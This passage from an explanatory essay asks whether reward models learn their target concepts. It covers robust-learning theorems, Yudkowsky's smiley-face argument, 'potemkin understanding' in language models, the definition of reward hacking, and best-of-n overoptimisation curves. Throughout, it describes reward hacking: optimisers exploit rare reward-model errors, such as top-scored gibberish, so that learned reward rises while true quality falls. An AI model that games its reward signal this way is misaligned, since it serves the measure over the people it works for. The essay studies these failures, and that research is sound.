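The same formula holds for ordinary learning. Montasser (2026) had reached this result slightly earlier by a different method in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*. The best previous bound could grow exponentially with v.

This is consistent with the Gaussian model. For linear classifiers v is about d, so a learner that must work on any distribution already needs on the order of d examples for ordinary accuracy. The Gaussian data are an unusually easy case in which ordinary accuracy needs only one example and robustness needs √d, which is still much less than d.

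Both proofs use a majority vote of many classifiers, each trained robustly on a random part of the data. Each classifier may be wrong somewhere near almost every input. But they tend to be wrong in different places, so at any particular altered input only a few are wrong and the majority is right.

The new theorems don't make robust reward models easy to build. They assume that the learner knows which alterations an attacker can make and that these alterations don't change the correct label. But an optimiser working against a reward model can return any text, and nobody has a list of the changes that leave an answer's quality the same. Robust learning can also take a lot of computation. Montasser shows that for some sets of classifiers, a learner that uses robust training as a ready-made procedure must run it at least 2^(v+1) − 1 times, however much data it has. With v = 10 that is 2,047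 runs, whereas three runs and a vote are enough for ordinary learning.

An older theorem comes closest to showing a difference in kind. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) constructed a set of classifiers with a VC dimension of just 1, which makes ordinary learning very easy. They proved that a learner restricted to choosing one member of the set cannot learn it robustly, however much data it has. A learner that may combine several members by a vote can. The restriction is rather artificial for neural networks, since a few networks and a vote amount to one larger network.

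The definition of robustness also requires a classifier to get every alteration right. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives cases in which getting all but a small share of alterations right takes no more examples than ordinary learning, while getting every one right takes far more. A strong optimiser searches for the small share that remains, so withstanding it requires being right about everything within its reach. The theorems show that this is different from being right about almost everything, but not whether a classifier that achieves only the latter has the concept.

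## The view that both are failures to learn the concept

Suppose a classifier is right about almost everything and wrong only on inputs that a strong search would find. On the opposing view, it has not learned the concept. Scoring gibberish highly and scoring the wrong drawer highly are then the same kind of error, a semantic one.

### One function, two descriptions

The argument is short:

1. A concept sorts every possible case into those it applies to and those it doesn't.
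2. If two concepts sort even one case differently, they are different concepts.
3. The concept that a model has is the one that matches how the model sorts every case.
4. A model that makes mistakes sorts some cases differently from the target concept.
5. So it has a different concept.

The first two premises rely on the idea of an extension, the set of all things a concept applies to. The extension of "prime number" contains 2, 3 and 5 but not 9, so anyone whose concept applies to 9 has some other concept, such as "prime number or 9". The fourth premise is close to a definition of a mistake. People who believe there are two kinds of error reject the third premise, because they think someone can mean "prime" and still call 9 prime by accident.

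Only the differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so the cases it sorts are pairs of responses, and it sorts them by ranking one above the other. This makes the view quite strict. If OpenAI's sentiment model ranked a story about a wedding above an equally happy one about a reunion, then on this view it had some concept other than "positive sentiment", even if it recognised every happy story as happy.

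In the one-in-a-million example, let C be the set of good responses and let E, as before, be the set of rare bad responses that get top scores. "Concept C with a defect on E" and "concept C-or-E without a defect" describe the same function, which accepts everything in C, everything in E and nothing else. So no test that records only scores can support one description over the other, however thorough it is.

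This shows less than it may seem to, because the redescription works in both directions. Someone who wanted to rescue Robometer could say that it has the concept "opened the requested drawer", with a defect for neighbouring drawers. That sounds like special pleading, but it fits the scores exactly as well as "opened a drawer" does. To conclude that the model has the concept "C or E", one still needs the third premise, which the equivalence doesn't support. The equivalence does mean that evidence for a structural error has to come from somewhere other than the scores, such as the inside of the network. (Saul Kripke's sceptical argument about rule-following raises a similar worry about people.)

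The two redescriptions also differ in how much they explain. "Opened a drawer" is short, and it predicts what Robometer will do with a drawer nobody has tested. "A good answer, or one of these strings" has to include the whole list of strings, and it doesn't help predict the next one. The high-scoring strings may share some property that a network can detect and people can't, but unless someone finds it, calling the gibberish error semantic mostly labels the error without explaining it.

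### Molecular smiley faces

In *Magical Categories* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of this view while criticising a proposal by Bill Hibbard. Hibbard had suggested in 2001 that simple machines could learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, its recognisers would be more accurate than people, and pictures of smiley faces certainly would not fool them.

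Yudkowsky answered with a toy data set. It has three positive examples, all smiles, and eight negative examples, which are frowns, cats and vehicles. The machine is later given a fourth smile and two molecular smiley faces, among other new things. One way of classifying everything accepts only the four smiles, while another also accepts the two molecular faces. Both classify all eleven training examples correctly, so which one the machine learns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others.

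There are 16 possible pictures made of 2 × 2 black or white pixels, and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Each way of sorting them is a candidate for the concept. Each labelled picture halves the number of candidates, so ten labels leave 64. For pictures of 256 × 256 pixels, Yudkowsky counts 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Any realistic number of labels leaves almost all of these images unlabelled, and every way of sorting the unlabelled ones is still a candidate.

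Held-out tests don't help if they come from the same source as the training data. Yudkowsky retells a story in which the US Army trained a network on 100 photographs to detect camouflaged tanks. It classified another 100 photographs perfectly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and says it may not be true.

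This point applies to learning in general, but Yudkowsky adds that concepts like "smile" are especially hard to learn when people use them to say what they want, because the boundary then depends on their values. We know at once that a molecular smiley face isn't the kind of smile that Hibbard's machine should produce, but someone sorting artworks might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, though she is only paint. New technology also raises considerations that had no effect on the old labels. Nobody could learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether to switch off life support for a patient with severe brain damage, because the people labelling them would not have had to consider that question.

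Yudkowsky's explanation fits the smiley faces better than the gibberish. People don't need subtle values or a moral argument to see that a string of repeated fragments is a worse answer than GPT-5's, yet the reward model got it wrong. The counting argument covers the gibberish, but it shows only that a network could have learned a strange concept, not that real networks usually do, since their inductive biases might resemble ours.

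Hibbard's optimism has held up fairly well on ordinary inputs, as Skywork's reward model shows. But he promised that the recogniser wouldn't be fooled, and a superintelligent machine would search much harder for ways to fool it than the team that found the gibberish did.

The original proposal would have failed even if the machine had learned the concept "smile" perfectly, because "smile" was the wrong target concept. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that agrees with Hibbard about every human facial expression. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces in a permanent smile.

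### Exams written for people

People also learn from few examples, yet we usually trust a short exam to show whether a student has understood something. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) try to explain why such exams work for people and may not work for language models.

They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f. It takes any relevant string, such as a definition or an example, and returns 1 if the string is valid and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. People's possible interpretations form a set F_h, which the paper assumes to be small because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of questions with this property:

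if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A haiku, for example, is a short poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose the only people who misunderstand the form are those who think the pattern is 5-8-5 and those who think any three-line poem counts. Asking someone whether a 5-7-5 poem and a 4-4-4 poem are haiku is then enough to test whether they understand the form, because the first group would reject the 5-7-5 poem and the second would accept the 4-4-4 poem.

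A machine might get both right and also accept a page of commas. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, passing the exam no longer proves anything about the remaining cases. Mancoridis and colleagues say a model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets every keystone question right and anything else wrong, even a single string. A reward model that passed such an exam on "good response" and failed only on E would meet this definition.

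To measure how common this is, they tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing new ones under given constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

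| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Producing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The columns differ in the first row because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification errors, so that a rate of 1 would mean guessing. This is a legitimate way to compare a model with chance, but a reader who sees 0.55 may well think the models got more than half of the questions wrong.

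In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, said that the word didn't rhyme. To test for this kind of contradiction more widely, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and classify it in a separate conversation. The reported scores are double the contradiction rates, which were about 32% for GPT-4o and 11% on average for nine models.

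These contradictions are a problem for the redescription argument. If a model writes a poem as a slant rhyme and then classifies it as not being one, it has classified the same poem in two ways, and there may be no function that describes its concept. A reward model gives the same input the same score every time, so some function always fits its scores. The argument therefore suits reward models better than the language models in this experiment.

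The experiment's most serious weakness is that nobody gave the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. Students often memorise definitions that they can't apply, so a correct definition may not show understanding even in humans. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. These examples are persuasive about particular failures but don't show how often humans would fail. Some labels are also debatable. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists hired online judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A model that reasonably disagreed with those experts would be marked as failing.

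The researchers checked whether a longer exam would help. They required correct classifications as well as a definition, and counted a model as having understood the concept if it then got ten more questions right. Longer exams improved the results only modestly. But ten correct answers in a row is a hard test, since a model that is right 90% of the time on independent questions passes it only 35% of the time.

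The models tested are now well out of date, and the results don't suggest a simple trend. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, contradicted itself much less often than DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't (2% against about 7%, without the doubling). In another test, models wrote questions related to one they had got right, then answered them and graded the answers. R1 did worse than V3 on this test, with a doubled failure rate of 0.50 against 0.38. Mancoridis and colleagues call these rates a lower bound because a model can also approve its own wrong answers. But arithmetic slips also count as failures, so the rates are not a lower bound on how often models lack the concept.

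### Is ordinary moral judgement enough?

A similar disagreement about exams and understanding began in October 2023, when Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked what GPT-4 had shown about human values. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had long illustrated the danger of AI with stories about badly specified wishes. In one, a genie asked to get your mother out of a building throws her out. Nate Soares of MIRI used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey told it only to fill a cauldron.

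GPT-4 rarely makes mistakes like these. It answers moral questions sensibly and usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say. Barnett thinks it is close to solving a problem MIRI called value identification, which requires a function that people can consult and that reliably rates outcomes as good or bad. An AI that merely understood human values might not provide such a function, because it could lie or stay silent. Barnett thinks GPT-4 nearly provides one, at about the level of an ordinary person, and that people at MIRI should therefore expect alignment to be easier than they had thought. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected AI never to understand them.

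Several people disagreed in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into the AI's preferences, and that MIRI's arguments had always been about preferences. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, added that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad values. An AI with mistaken beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, but an AI that doesn't care about people can still be an excellent chemist. Another commenter answered that training can penalise bad behaviour as directly as it penalises false predictions. Bensinger thought such penalties give no protection against an AI that behaves well only to serve some other goal.

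The distinction between prediction and preference matters less for a reward model, because developers tell an optimiser to maximise the model's prediction of what people will prefer. In a more relevant comment, Vojta Kovarik grants that current language models do care about our preferences, but thinks the problem was always to make powerful systems care robustly, including under much more optimisation pressure. One thing that would change Kovarik's mind is a language model that nobody can trick into misbehaving, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

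Barnett says one could hypothetically connect the function to a general-purpose maximiser and get a benevolent AI. The gibberish experiment did something similar on a small scale and got nonsense. This is evidence that good judgement in ordinary cases isn't enough when someone optimises hard against it. It isn't decisive against Barnett, because the experiment's function was an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward head, and a much larger model that people question in words might be harder to fool.

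The evidence about what MIRI used to say is also mixed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that the real problem was communicating the boundaries of categories like "good", which supports Barnett's reading. But in the same essay he also stressed borderline cases that nobody has imagined yet, and the familiar moral questions that GPT-4 answers well don't test those. Barnett later regretted the careless wording of his post but stood by its content.

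Barnett and Soares disagree about what standard of judgement to demand, and Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than a person's. When asked whether ordinary people can single out concepts that are robustly worth optimising for, Soares said they can't, at least not directly or in a form suitable for a superintelligent optimiser. Barnett asked whether he meant that humans in general can't do it or that only extraordinary ones can. Soares answered that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, if the result didn't have to be ready for such an optimiser.

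No success today could meet Soares's standard, because nobody can yet test a function against a superintelligence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes this sort of complaint in its title. The complaint is weaker for reward models, since researchers can already search harder against them and see what happens.

### Does anyone have a concept?

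The view seems to prove too much if ordinary people can't meet its standard either. People misjudge things when they are tired or looking at visual illusions. Suppose someone sorts poems into haiku and non-haiku and gets 1% of them wrong. The chance of getting 1,000 poems right is 0.99^1,000, or about one in 23,000. Taken literally, the argument implies that this person almost certainly lacks the concept of a haiku and instead has a similar, nameless concept that probably changes from day to day.

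The framework behind potemkin understanding has the same difficulty, though it is easier to miss. It assumes that a person who passes the exam interprets every string correctly, as f\* does, but no real person does. The assumption is reasonable only if we ignore people's slips, and we then need a reason to count a machine's.

Some defenders could accept the conclusion and say that perhaps no two people have exactly the same concept, and that conversation works because their concepts overlap enough. This position is consistent, but it makes "the model failed to learn the concept" much less informative, since the annotators who supplied the training data also failed to learn it. To describe what went wrong, defenders would then have to say how much the model's concept overlaps with the target, and where.

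Another reply is that the standard should depend on the use. A slightly wrong concept of a good answer does little harm in conversation, where nobody is searching for its worst consequences, but it can ruin a system that maximises it. This is sensible advice for engineers, and it explains why Soares wants more than ordinary human judgement. But it only gives a reason not to trust the model's concept under strong search, and doesn't show that the model has a different concept.

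The best reply is probably that people correct themselves. Someone who misjudges a haiku can count the syllables and withdraw the judgement. The philosopher Tyler Burge described a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh, but accepts that he was wrong when a doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. It seems more natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis than a true belief about some other disease. On this account, the extension of a person's concept depends on what they would accept after checking, not on every judgement they make. A reward model can't check anything, so its score is final and this reply doesn't cover its errors.

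That answers the objection, but only by giving up the third premise for anyone who can check their judgements. It also makes the result depend on how a machine works. GPT-4o's failed rhyme, which it recognised when asked, looks more like a person's slip than a missing concept, although Mancoridis and colleagues present it as an example of potemkin understanding. A reward model is harder to classify, because the language model it is built on may still be able to tell gibberish from a good answer.

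## The view that the answer depends on the inputs and the search

A pocket thermometer may be accurate between −10 and 50 °C but useless in an oven, so whether it measures temperature depends on which temperatures we mean. On this view, reward models are similar, and "the model has learned the concept" is true or false only once someone specifies a range of inputs and how intensive the search will be. Skywork's reward model would then have the concept of a good answer for moderate best-of-n on the five tasks where that worked, but not for reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

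### A definition in terms of policies

Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average learned reward. A reward model has the target concept relative to a set of policies if the set contains no pair π and π′ with

Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π)

So switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the learned reward while lowering the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a pair of reward functions "hackable" if such a switch is possible and "unhackable" if it isn't. They wanted to know when a learned reward is safe to optimise, so using their condition to test whether a system has a concept goes beyond their purpose.

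Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. Suppose the learned reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. If every policy is a fixed list of rooms, no switch between policies raises the learned reward while lowering the true reward. This changes if the robot can act at random. A policy that cleans the attic and kitchen 90% of the time, and nothing otherwise, earns on average 0.9 in learned reward and 1.8 in true reward. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 in both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the learned reward and lowers the true reward, so the same reward function has become hackable just because the set of policies grew.

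Skalse and colleagues prove that over all policies, a learned reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The proof is simplest for a single prompt. If neither reward is trivial and no hack exists, meaning that no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other, then some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Mixing these two in the right proportion matches any given policy's true reward, and mixing them in a possibly different proportion matches its learned reward. If the proportions differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which would be a hack. The proportions must therefore be equal for every policy, so the two rewards rank all policies identically.

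This standard is extremely demanding. Suppose three responses are truly worth 0, 1 and 3, and a reward model scores them 0, 2 and 3. It ranks every pair of responses correctly. But a policy that picks the worst or the best response with equal probability earns 1.5 in both true and learned reward, while a policy that always gives the middle response earns 1 in true reward and 2 in learned reward. The reward model scores the worse policy higher, so it lacks the concept if the standard covers all policies.

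The theorem still applies when training stays close to the starting policy, because it holds for any set that contains some policy and all sufficiently small variations on it. The set of all policies within a given KL distance of the starting policy is one such set, however small the distance. But for a finite set of policies, a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable reward always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line, as mixtures of the same two policies do.

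Under the relative view, the set of policies therefore can't include every nearby policy, or the answer would be negative for practically every reward model at every search strength. A more useful set contains only the policies that a particular search produces, such as best-of-1, best-of-2 and so on up to some n. Skalse and colleagues similarly propose weighting misordered policies by how likely optimisation is to reach them.

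### One reward model, several verdicts

In the one-in-a-million example, suppose the true values of ordinary responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while the overrated responses in E have a true value of −5.

| Number of candidates n | Chance of returning a response in E | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 3.76 |
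| 26,000 | 2.6% | 3.85 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 3.49 |
| 670,000 | 49% | about 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −1.37 |

Up to about 26,000 candidates, more search raises both the score and the true quality, so the reward model has the concept relative to those policies. Beyond that, the score still rises but true quality falls, so the same reward model lacks the concept relative to the policies found by the larger search.

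The table also shows that the answer depends on what counts as failure, as well as on the range of inputs and the strength of the search. At n = 100,000 the search has gone too far, but its results are still much better than the starting policy's. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls Skalse and colleagues' notion of unhackability too restrictive and argues that a definition should set a threshold for the true reward. By its own definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, reward hacking occurs when the policy that is best under the learned reward earns less true reward than a reference policy. With the starting policy as the reference, best-of-n counts as failing only once n reaches about 670,000.

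Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a related objection to measuring performance by its distance from the best possible policy, because a system can fall well short of the best and still do a lot of good. They propose comparing the system's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it.

### Low error before the search, high regret after it

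The usual measure in theoretical work is still regret, the amount of true reward that a policy loses compared with some better policy. In their theory of the perils of optimising learned rewards, Fluri and colleagues divide regret by the gap in true reward between the best and worst possible policies.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a reward model's low error on the starting policy's responses doesn't ensure low regret after best-of-n search. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on those responses. For any small ε and any n, they construct a case in which regret is at least about ε√n, ignoring logarithmic factors and provided the reward scale is large enough to allow it.

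A reward model with a small average error can still cause a large loss under search if the error is concentrated on responses the starting policy rarely produces. Suppose the reward model overrates some responses by s, and the starting policy produces them with total probability 1/n. The average squared error is then only s²/n. But best-of-n draws at least one of these responses about 63% of the time, and if s is large enough to rank them first, it loses roughly s each time it draws one. If ε is the root-mean-square error, then s = ε√n, so any fixed ε above zero allows a large loss once n is large enough.

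What keeps regret bounded is a limit on how far the search reweights responses. Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which the new policy has made response y more likely, and let C be the average of w² under the starting policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under the new policy ≤ √(C × ε²)

When the error on the set E has size 1, ε² is one in a million. A policy that gives E a 55% share has a C of about 300,000, so the bound is 0.55, which equals the policy's average error.

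Huang and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee regret below ¼√(C × ε²), where C is now calculated for the target policy, the one we hope to match. Best-of-n generally has higher regret than this limit, even with the ideal n. It comes close if the target policy makes no response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the starting policy does. An algorithm that penalises the average of w² instead of the KL divergence achieves regret of the same order as the limit, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a bound that covers rare errors because it depends on the reward model's largest error on any response, but sampling from the starting policy can't measure that error.

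The number of labels needed to repair a learned reward depends on which outputs are labelled. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) analyse a model with rare bad outputs that the learned reward overrates, and a repair that corrects only labelled outputs. With 1,000 bad outputs, a combined probability of one in a million and a 1% allowed chance of failure, their formulas show that even 1.6 billion labels on the starting policy's outputs would probably leave some bad outputs uncorrected, and strong enough optimisation would then find them. About 23,000 labels are enough if the outputs come from a distribution that covers whatever policies optimisation might produce. They construct that distribution by assuming that the true reward is close to the learned one, which they concede is usually impossible to verify.

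### How true reward rises and falls in practice

Gao and colleagues produced the classic measurements. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its choices. Let d be the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. True reward, measured from its starting value, followed

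R(d) = d(a − b × d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

with constants a and b that they fitted separately for each method. The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The second returns to zero at e times the distance of its peak, or about 7.4 times the KL. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

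Fitting such a curve at low search strength can't reliably show where the safe range ends. Smooth curves describe errors that appear gradually as the search gets stronger, and they can't rule out a rare and severe error at higher strength, such as one caused by a set like E. In the example above, true quality at n = 1,000 is 3.23 with E and 3.24 without it. With E, it then peaks at a KL of 9.2 and all the gains are gone by 12.4, a much steeper fall than the formula allows.

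Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods. Search strength is therefore not a single quantity, and any verdict that depends on it has to be stated for a particular search method.

More data extends the safe range slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter stand-in, 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 candidates. The highest true reward that search could reach grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward models. In their theoretical model, M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, and the best of 2M draws from a normal distribution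 improves only as √log M. They recommend letting the KL budget grow with log M. For best-of-n, KL is about log n − 1, so n can grow roughly in proportion to M.

The verdict can also change abruptly as the search gets harder. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that choose their movements by searching against a learned reward. At each step, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations proposes a plan, and the planner generates 256 variations on it. The planner weights each plan by exp(score/λ) and carries out the first action of the weighted average, so a lower λ means a harder search. They trained one set of reward models on 300 human comparisons of drawer-opening attempts, and the labels agreed with the true ranking 97.6% of the time when the labeller expressed a preference. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with the gentlest search, but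 failed in all 20 when λ was 0.1 or below.

Bakshi and Bose also ran the planner with the true reward, a useful check because search can fail even when the reward is correct. On a simulated running robot, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980 with the true reward but lowered it from 480 to 262 with the learned reward. On a hopping robot, however, harder search gave worse results even with the true reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and couldn't predict some falls. A drop in true reward therefore doesn't always come from an error in the reward model.

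### Robustness to scale

If the verdict depends on search strength, a reward model that passes today may fail when someone attaches it to a stronger optimiser. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) calls a design robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the AI system's power staying limited. One check is to imagine that the system really did maximise its objective. The reward model with the set E clearly fails this test. A design is robust to scaling down if it doesn't depend on the system being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that takes only actions it predicts humans would approve of. This is fine if the predictions are perfect, but if they are poor, the system could end up pursuing some arbitrary goal.

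A design is robust to relative scale if it doesn't need its parts to be similarly powerful. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems, a much stronger suggester may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. A policy and its reward model fit this description quite well. The commenter adamShimi doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the other two, since developers often train both parts in the same way and have no particular reason to expect one to become stronger than the other.

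Developers can try to keep the reward model and the policy matched by retraining the reward model on the latest policy's outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human judges. The gap between learned and true reward shrank, especially when they kept the comparisons from earlier rounds, but a small gap remained after the fourth round with every method they used.

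Another option is to limit the search. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, but that limiting its capabilities by the right amount both prevents this and produces valuable results. Garrabrant accepts that we may have to rely on systems that aren't robust and avoid pushing them too far, but he expects capabilities to rise quickly. If they do, any verdict that depends on today's search strength is a poor basis for confidence.

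### Does the view explain anything?

One might object that calling the concept relative only restates what we already knew, that the reward model works under weak search and fails under strong search.

I think the view does better than this, because it lets us predict when an error will appear. Bakshi and Bose study the optimal policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β, where a larger 1/β means a stronger search. They prove that as 1/β rises, average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and learned reward under the current policy. This holds because each response's log-probability changes at a rate equal to its learned reward minus the current average. Stronger search therefore starts to lower average true reward when the covariance turns negative, that is, when responses with higher learned reward tend to have lower true reward among those the policy now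 favours.

Suppose bad responses make up a share s of the current policy's output. They score L points above the average for ordinary responses and are truly worth D points less. Ordinary responses get correct scores with variance v. The covariance is then

(1 − s) × (v − s × L × D)

which turns negative once s × L × D exceeds v. With v = 1, L = 10 and D = 5, this happens when bad responses reach a 2% share. If the starting policy already produces them 5% of the time, even the gentlest search does harm. If it produces them once in a million responses, their share first has to grow 20,000-fold.

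This explains why some errors appear early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model that went from 42 correct answers out of 84 to 28 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, while its training reward rose. The logged KL distance was still only about 0.007, although logs often give KL per token rather than per response. An error that does damage this early probably involves something the model already did fairly often, such as sounding like a lawyer.

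Bakshi and Bose also used the formula to limit the search, after estimating their reward models' errors from 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, this kept 86–94% of the imitation policy's return. But the method can't detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

The formula also helps to explain why the boundary between semantic and structural errors is blurry. It includes how common an error is, how much the reward model overrates it and how bad it is, but not its cause. A misunderstanding will appear late if it affects only unusual cases, and a glitch will appear early if it affects many ordinary ones. For example, Robometer's preference for cubes from one side of the table looks more structural than semantic, yet it affected ordinary attempts. So we can't separate the two kinds of error by whether finding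 them takes weak or strong search.

The definition is less able to detect a misunderstood goal. When the robot trained against Robometer, both its learned reward and its rate of opening the correct drawer rose. If the true reward is just that success rate, Robometer passes the test for the starting and trained policies, even though the evidence of a wrong concept is strongest in its case. A defender of the definition can count wrong-drawer failures as a loss of true reward, or add policies that follow other instructions. Either change could reverse the result, but we know to make it only because we already suspect that Robometer rewards opening any drawer.

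The modest form of this view is that claims about what a reward model has learned should specify a range of inputs, as claims about calibration do. That seems right. The stronger form is that once we have the verdicts for every range and search strength, there is nothing more to know about what the model learned. The evidence here doesn't establish that. Two reward models for mathematics could score every answer identically as long as the search stays below 10,000 candidates, even though one checks the reasoning and the other recognises the answers to a fixed set of problems. They would get the same verdict below that limit, but a developer who wanted to search a thousand times harder, or add new problems, would want to know which one they had.

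## The view that a model has the concept only if it knows its limits

The mathematics reward model that recognises answers to a fixed set of problems would do much less harm if it did not score answers to any other problems. On another view of concepts, a model has learned a concept only if it can tell where its judgement stops being reliable.

Suppose a birdwatcher sees a white shape through fog and says, "I can't tell if that's a gull." This takes some grasp of what a gull is, because the birdwatcher has to know which features the fog is hiding. Someone who confidently calls a carrier bag a gull gives us more reason to wonder whether they know what the word means.

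The same reasoning applies to the set E of rare, overrated responses. A model that had learned "good response or member of E" would have no reason to be uncertain about a member of E. Uncertainty about such a response is therefore some evidence that the model learned "good response", whereas a confident error fits both explanations.

Philosophers have argued over a similar condition for animals. Donald Davidson held that a creature can't have beliefs unless it understands that a belief can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires language. Colin Allen's weaker proposal, in *Animal Concepts Revisited* (1999), is that it is reasonable to credit an animal with the concept of a tree if it reliably tells some trees from other things, can detect some of its own mistakes, and improves as a result. Allen offers these conditions as good evidence of a concept rather than as a definition of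 one.

### Calibrated on which inputs?

Calibration is the usual way to make "knowing one's limits" precise. Let f(X) be the probability that a classifier gives to the label 1, and let Y be the true label. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, call the classifier calibrated with respect to a distribution D if, for every probability c that it uses,

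P(Y = 1 | f(X) = c) = c, when inputs come from D

The Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between a reward model's scores for two responses into the probability that annotators prefer the higher-scoring one. When the gap is two points, annotators should prefer the higher-scoring response in 88% of pairs.

Suppose the reward model with the set E assigns each of its scores a 99.9999% chance of being right. It is perfectly calibrated on the starting policy's responses, where one score in a million is wrong. But best-of-n with a million candidates selects a member of E 63% of the time, so only 37% of the selected responses are scored correctly. The model and the confidence it assigns are the same in both cases, and ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem.

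"Calibrated off-distribution" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distributions. It can't mean all of them, because a model calibrated on every distribution would have to identify with certainty which of its scores were right. One possible distribution, for example, is a single response repeated forever. To be calibrated on it, a model must report 100% confidence if its score for that response is right and 0% if it is wrong.

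Measurements on a real reward model also depend on which text is changed. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model that judges summaries. They sorted its predictions into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each band by its number of predictions. This expected calibration error was 14.5% on English text. It rose to 20.0% when they translated the summaries into French, Spanish or German, but fell to 10.8% when they translated only the texts being summarized.

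They also damaged the summaries by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random. With light damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and calibration got worse. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on intact summaries. But a confidence near 50% is about right for any choice between two strings of nearly random words, so this improvement is less impressive than it sounds. None of these inputs came from a search for high scores, unlike the gibberish that fooled Skywork's reward model.

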